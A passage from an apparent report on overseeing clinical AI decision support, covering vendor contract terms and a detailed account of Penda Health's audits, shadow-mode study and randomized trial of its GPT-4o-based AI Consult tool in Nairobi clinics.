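Vendors' acceptance figures need the same caution. *KnowBench* (2026), a benchmark from the maker of Knowtex documentation software, reports that clinicians kept 97.99% of the content the software drafted. The paper acknowledges that keeping content doesn't prove it was correct, and that readers can't tell how much of it was template text that clinicians never meant to edit. The figure also covers only clinicians who adopted the software and continued using it. If a hospital made 98% a target, it would be asking staff to edit less, whether or not the drafts were correct.

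If managers insist on a target, they could set one for the committee's own work, such as reviewing every serious missed case within two weeks. They could also aim to raise both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because staff can't do that just by accepting more advice.

### Feedback to individual clinicians

Committees have good reason to give clinicians their own results. Clinicians often don't learn what happened to a patient after a shift, so they can't tell whether overriding the tool was wise. They also can't learn from a ward average whether they accept too much of its advice or too little.

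The case against using these results in performance management is stronger. Nurses in the Black Book survey already reported changing their documentation to avoid negative flags, and personal scores would give staff another reason to do so. Individual scores also vary a lot by chance. Suppose 20 doctors each see 20 wrong recommendations, and each doctor has a 70% chance of rejecting any one of them. The best doctor would typically score about 90% and the worst about 50%, and a manager would mistake this gap for a large difference in skill. Peer rankings, which Penda Health has used, carry the same risk if they are based on few cases.

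A reasonable compromise is to give clinicians private feedback and managers only group results. A respected colleague or educator who has no role in appraisals can go through a few cases with each clinician. Cases from an exercise suit this best because everyone has answered the same questions and reviewers know the right answers. The feedback should cover both good AI advice the clinician rejected and bad AI advice the clinician followed, since a clinician who hears only about rejecting good advice may start accepting everything.

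Privacy can't be absolute, because the hospital has to use its normal procedure for unsafe practice if a review finds care so dangerous that other patients may be at risk. The hospital should explain this exception to staff before collecting any data. In that procedure, it should judge the care the patient received and never treat disagreement with the tool as misconduct in itself.

### Terms for vendor tools

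A hospital may be unable to apply some of these remedies to software it doesn't control. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that the purchase terms state which monitoring duties belong to the maker and which to the hospital. According to ESG Dive, the Coalition for Health AI's playbooks include advice on managing outside developers. The hospital needs four rights in particular.

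**Update notices.** Hyperscribe's scores jumped after a change of language model, but another change could make a tool worse, so a hospital needs notice of updates. The vendor should give at least 30 days' notice of planned updates, describe any changes to the model, threshold, instructions and screen, and let the hospital test the new version on a fixed set of its own cases. Testing each version of Hyperscribe on all 823 cases cost about $3,600 in computing, although clinicians had first spent 919 hours preparing the criteria. A hospital could begin with 50 cases. It should also be able to return to the previous version if the new one does worse. Urgent security fixes can't wait 30 days, but the vendor should report them the same day.

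The vendor contract should list the log fields the hospital will receive, including the tool's output, its version and the time the output was displayed. The vendor should supply them in a format the hospital's analysts can use, at no extra charge. Access should continue after the contract ends, because a patient may suffer harm or complain much later. If a vendor won't explain how an imaging model works, the hospital can still compare its outputs with those of other models, as the system described by Stanford HAI does, and send reviewers the cases where the models disagree.

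**Incident reports.** A fault that harms a patient in one hospital may exist in every hospital that uses the same version of the tool. The vendor should warn all of them within a fixed time, such as 72 hours, and later share the cause and the correction. Each hospital should report faults to the vendor, as well as making any report the law requires. The contract mustn't prevent a hospital from discussing faults with other hospitals or publishing what it found.

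**The right to switch off.** The hospital should be able to turn a tool off immediately, for one ward or everywhere, without the vendor's permission or a financial penalty. It should also be able to turn off one part, such as a pre-ticked order, and keep the rest. Ngwu argues that the hospital remains responsible for local oversight even when a vendor supplies the documentation and updates, and it can't meet that responsibility if only the vendor can stop the tool. Staff should test the switch before launch and once a year afterwards, including on a night shift, to check that the alerts stop and the rest of the health record keeps working.

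## Penda Health's programme from start to finish

Penda Health is a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. It audited a language-model tool, compared clinicians with and without it, and found that staff were leaving many of its warnings unresolved. Penda then changed the software, coached its staff, and measured again. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They treat patients of all ages, often without a senior colleague to ask.

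The tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns comments on them. The clinician makes every decision.

### The audit of the first version

In the first version of the tool, launched in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button when they wanted advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use grew from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, so it couldn't catch mistakes they made when wrongly confident.

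Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. For each case, the team compared the notes before the advice, the advice and the final notes. It scored the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The advice scored 5 in 64 cases, 4 in 21 and 3 in 14, and one case had too little documentation to score. The team found no harmful advice but many correct suggestions that clinicians had ignored.

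*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and less reassuring review. A panel of physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), including 37 with major safety concerns. If 7.8% of the advice in Penda's audit had been harmful by the same standard, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably used different standards or saw different kinds of advice. The panel may have been too strict, since one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns and many of the 37 were judgement calls. But a hospital that relied only on its own team's audit would not have learned that other doctors disagreed.

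According to the review, 58% of the harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes, whereas the tool's advice reduced the risk in only 22% of the cases where the clinician's first notes raised a safety concern. The 58% probably exaggerates the tool's influence, because most of the major concerns were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who changed nothing in such a case would count as following harmful advice, so the gap between the two figures may not mean that clinicians preferred bad advice.

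### Green, yellow and red outputs

Penda rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. Since January 2025, the software has checked the notes each time a clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medications, and moves on. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

| Output | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
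| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell that the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

After acknowledging a red output, the clinician can change the decision or keep it. If the clinician changes it, the model checks the notes again.

Penda had to experiment with the timing and the thresholds. At first it checked the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. Early versions gave too many red outputs for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing would wait in case a warning was still coming.

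### The comparison in shadow mode

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Some clinicians left before the start, so 57 had access and 49 did not. For those without access, the tool ran in shadow mode, which let Penda count the warnings they would have seen. The first month was an introductory period, and the main results cover 1 March onwards.

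The study's abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the two groups contain 20,589 and 18,990, a total of 39,579. Subtracting the 1,166 visits that involved clinicians from both groups from the 40,745 visits with patient consent gives the same total, so 39,579 is the better figure.

Splitting clinicians within each clinic kept neighbourhood differences from distorting the comparison, but it also put both groups in the same buildings. One clinician with access said better notes had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without it, which suggests some contamination.

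In three of the five safety reports from the group without access, shadow mode had hidden red outputs from the clinician that might have prevented the lapse. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, died. The comparison was defensible because nobody had yet shown that the tool helped patients and a Kenyan ethics committee had approved the study. But a committee planning a similar study should consider having someone watch the hidden outputs and intervene in emergencies, even though this would slightly weaken the comparison.

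### What "left in red" can mean

Penda's main measure of the tool's influence was the "left in red" rate:

$$\text{left in red rate} = \frac{\text{visits whose final output in any category was red}}{\text{all visits}}$$

Suppose a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and gets a red output. The visit is left in red if the clinician keeps the drug, but not if the clinician removes it and the next output is green.

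A visit can be left in red for three reasons, and each needs a different response. The checks in the table are suggestions, not Penda's own procedure.

| Reason | How to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician never saw the warning | Look for a record that it appeared on the screen | Repair the software or change when it checks the notes |
| The clinician closed it without reading it | Measure the time between the pop-up and the click | Reduce unnecessary warnings and coach the clinician |
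| The clinician read it and refused | Ask the clinician and have a reviewer judge the case | Change the tool if the clinician was right |

These reasons can be impossible to tell apart later. Early in the study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red outputs recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The clinician had access to the tool, but red outputs weren't yet reliably visible and the software wasn't recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so Korom and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the recommendations.

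### How Penda halved the rate

At the start, 35–40% of visits in each group ended with a red output, and over the first month the rate was only slightly lower with the tool than without it. Without the shadow-mode group for comparison, Penda might have credited the tool with every visit that ended without a red output.

Penda reviewed the red outputs and judged them generally good, so it looked for reasons clinicians weren't acting on them. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the software had slowed as more people used it at once. Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the drugs, so warnings came too late to be useful. Penda coached them to write the notes during the visit.

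From March, Penda added a campaign to get clinicians to act on the warnings. Respected clinicians in each clinic, called peer champions, showed colleagues how they used the tool and gave weekly coaching. At teaching sessions, leaders discussed real cases in which a red output had improved care. Penda also sent each clinician with access to the tool their own "left in red" rate and showed which tenth of their peers they ranked in. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

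Because Penda assigned clinicians at random, this gap is good evidence that the tool and the campaign together changed what clinicians recorded. It doesn't show which part of the campaign worked, or how much of the fall came from faster software. Penda could have measured the effect of the rankings by sending them to only a random half of the clinicians with access.

The rankings may have been least helpful to the clinicians who most needed to improve. The share of visits left in red fell from 20% to zero at the 10th percentile, which represents some of the best clinicians on this measure. Clinicians near the middle improved too, but the rate at the 90th percentile rose again towards the end. Weekly scores also vary by chance. At about 31 visits a week, the average in the main period, a clinician with a true rate of 20% could easily score anywhere from 6% to 34%. A rate of zero isn't necessarily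 good, because the clinician may have accepted the model's advice when it was wrong, which is the usual danger of making acceptance a target.

Korom and colleagues credit the campaign with making the tool more effective at preventing errors. The tool was associated with 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month and 13% fewer in the main period, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16%. But a rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that chance could explain either increase. The reduction in test-ordering errors was smaller in the main period than in the first month.

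### Errors and patient outcomes

To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The error rates below are approximations derived from the published reductions.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
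|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The tool was associated with one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits, a large effect if the ratings are right. But the physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits that used the tool.

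Clinicians with access to the tool also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits in which the first output in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% for clinicians without access. They may have learned to give better care, or to write notes that the model was less likely to rate red. Penda could have found out more by hiding the outputs from these clinicians for a few weeks afterwards and having someone observe their visits.

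Patients didn't report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they weren't feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. The study had fewer than 8,000 answers per group. It would have needed roughly 24,000 per group to detect a difference that small reliably, even without accounting for the clustering of patients by clinician.

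Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor guide to the quality of the care they had received. Of those given inappropriate drugs, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones, perhaps because the first group had got the drugs they wanted. A clinic that judged its care mainly by this measure might have concluded that inappropriate prescribing was good for patients.

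The typical visit also took longer, at 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Across 1,000 visits a day, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would take up about 57 hours of clinicians' time.

### Reasons to doubt the fall in errors

OpenAI made the model, paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the visits and helped to analyse and report the results. Of the 18 authors, seven worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. The researchers published their analysis code but couldn't release the patient data, so outsiders can check the method but not the result. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a good reason to want an independent trial.

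The ratings are a more serious problem, because the physicians saw only the notes and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who had always asked about fever would appear to improve just by starting to record the answer. Physicians also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions in the group with the tool. This is harder to explain by fuller notes, though a prescription can also look more appropriate if the note records the right symptoms.

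Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits, and both models' ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did. This adds little reassurance because another OpenAI model had already checked the notes. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians may therefore have learned to write what such models rate highly.

With only 106 clinicians, one group could have been more skilled than the other by chance. Adjusting for the clinician, the clinic and some patient characteristics gave similar results for diagnosis and treatment, but the reduction in testing errors was no longer statistically significant. The two groups also started with similar shares of initial red outputs, so a large difference in skill is less likely.

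The "left in red" rate has a different weakness, because it uses the model's opinion as the standard. Korom and colleagues checked that standard by comparing the final colour with the physicians' ratings.

| Final output | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with a testing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

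The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but almost uninformative about testing. Even for diagnosis, physicians found no error in more than half of the visits left in red. Some clinicians complained of red outputs when they prescribed injections for patients who couldn't keep tablets down. The rate is therefore useful for finding visits to review, but Penda shouldn't use it alone to judge whether a clinician's decisions were right.

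### The later randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the rebuilt tool at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers randomized 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death.

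Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, possibly because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without it. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

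The trial's results therefore make a large benefit within two weeks unlikely but do not rule out a small one. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

Physicians again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. But the trial found no clear difference in several specific decisions, including antibiotics for patients with fever and the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. If the tool had improved care as much as the ratings suggest, some of these decisions might have changed too. The comparisons were often small, though, and could have missed a real improvement. The antibiotics comparison, for example, included only 315 patients.

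The trial also included an expert review, which the left in red rate can't replace. A panel examined 1,000 red outputs and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28% of cases. Clinicians often didn't make the right decision after a good warning, even when they followed part of the advice.

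Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives for using the tool, so its results don't show what the tool could achieve with Penda's full campaign. The trial also began four days after the rollout ended, so habits that some control clinicians had learned from the tool may have hidden part of the tool's effect.

Fourteen days may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it without the tool. She can't be certain, but if she is right, the child might have seemed well for two weeks without the referral, in which case the trial would have recorded no treatment failure.

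Penda has a reasonable case for keeping the tool while the benefit is uncertain. The model cost about 4 cents per patient in the trial, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower with the tool. However, the researchers hadn't planned the spending analysis in advance and didn't count the full cost of running the system. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the longer visits in the earlier study may not last. The researchers found no serious harm attributable to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

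Robert Korom told Time that Penda probably wouldn't want its clinicians to be completely without AI Consult. His colleague Sarah Kiptinness said Penda wanted to give more individual feedback, such as telling a clinician who manages pregnancies well what to improve in treating children. If every clinician gets the tool, Penda will lose its comparison group. It could still test each update to the model by randomly assigning clinicians to the old or new version, so that everyone keeps access to the tool.
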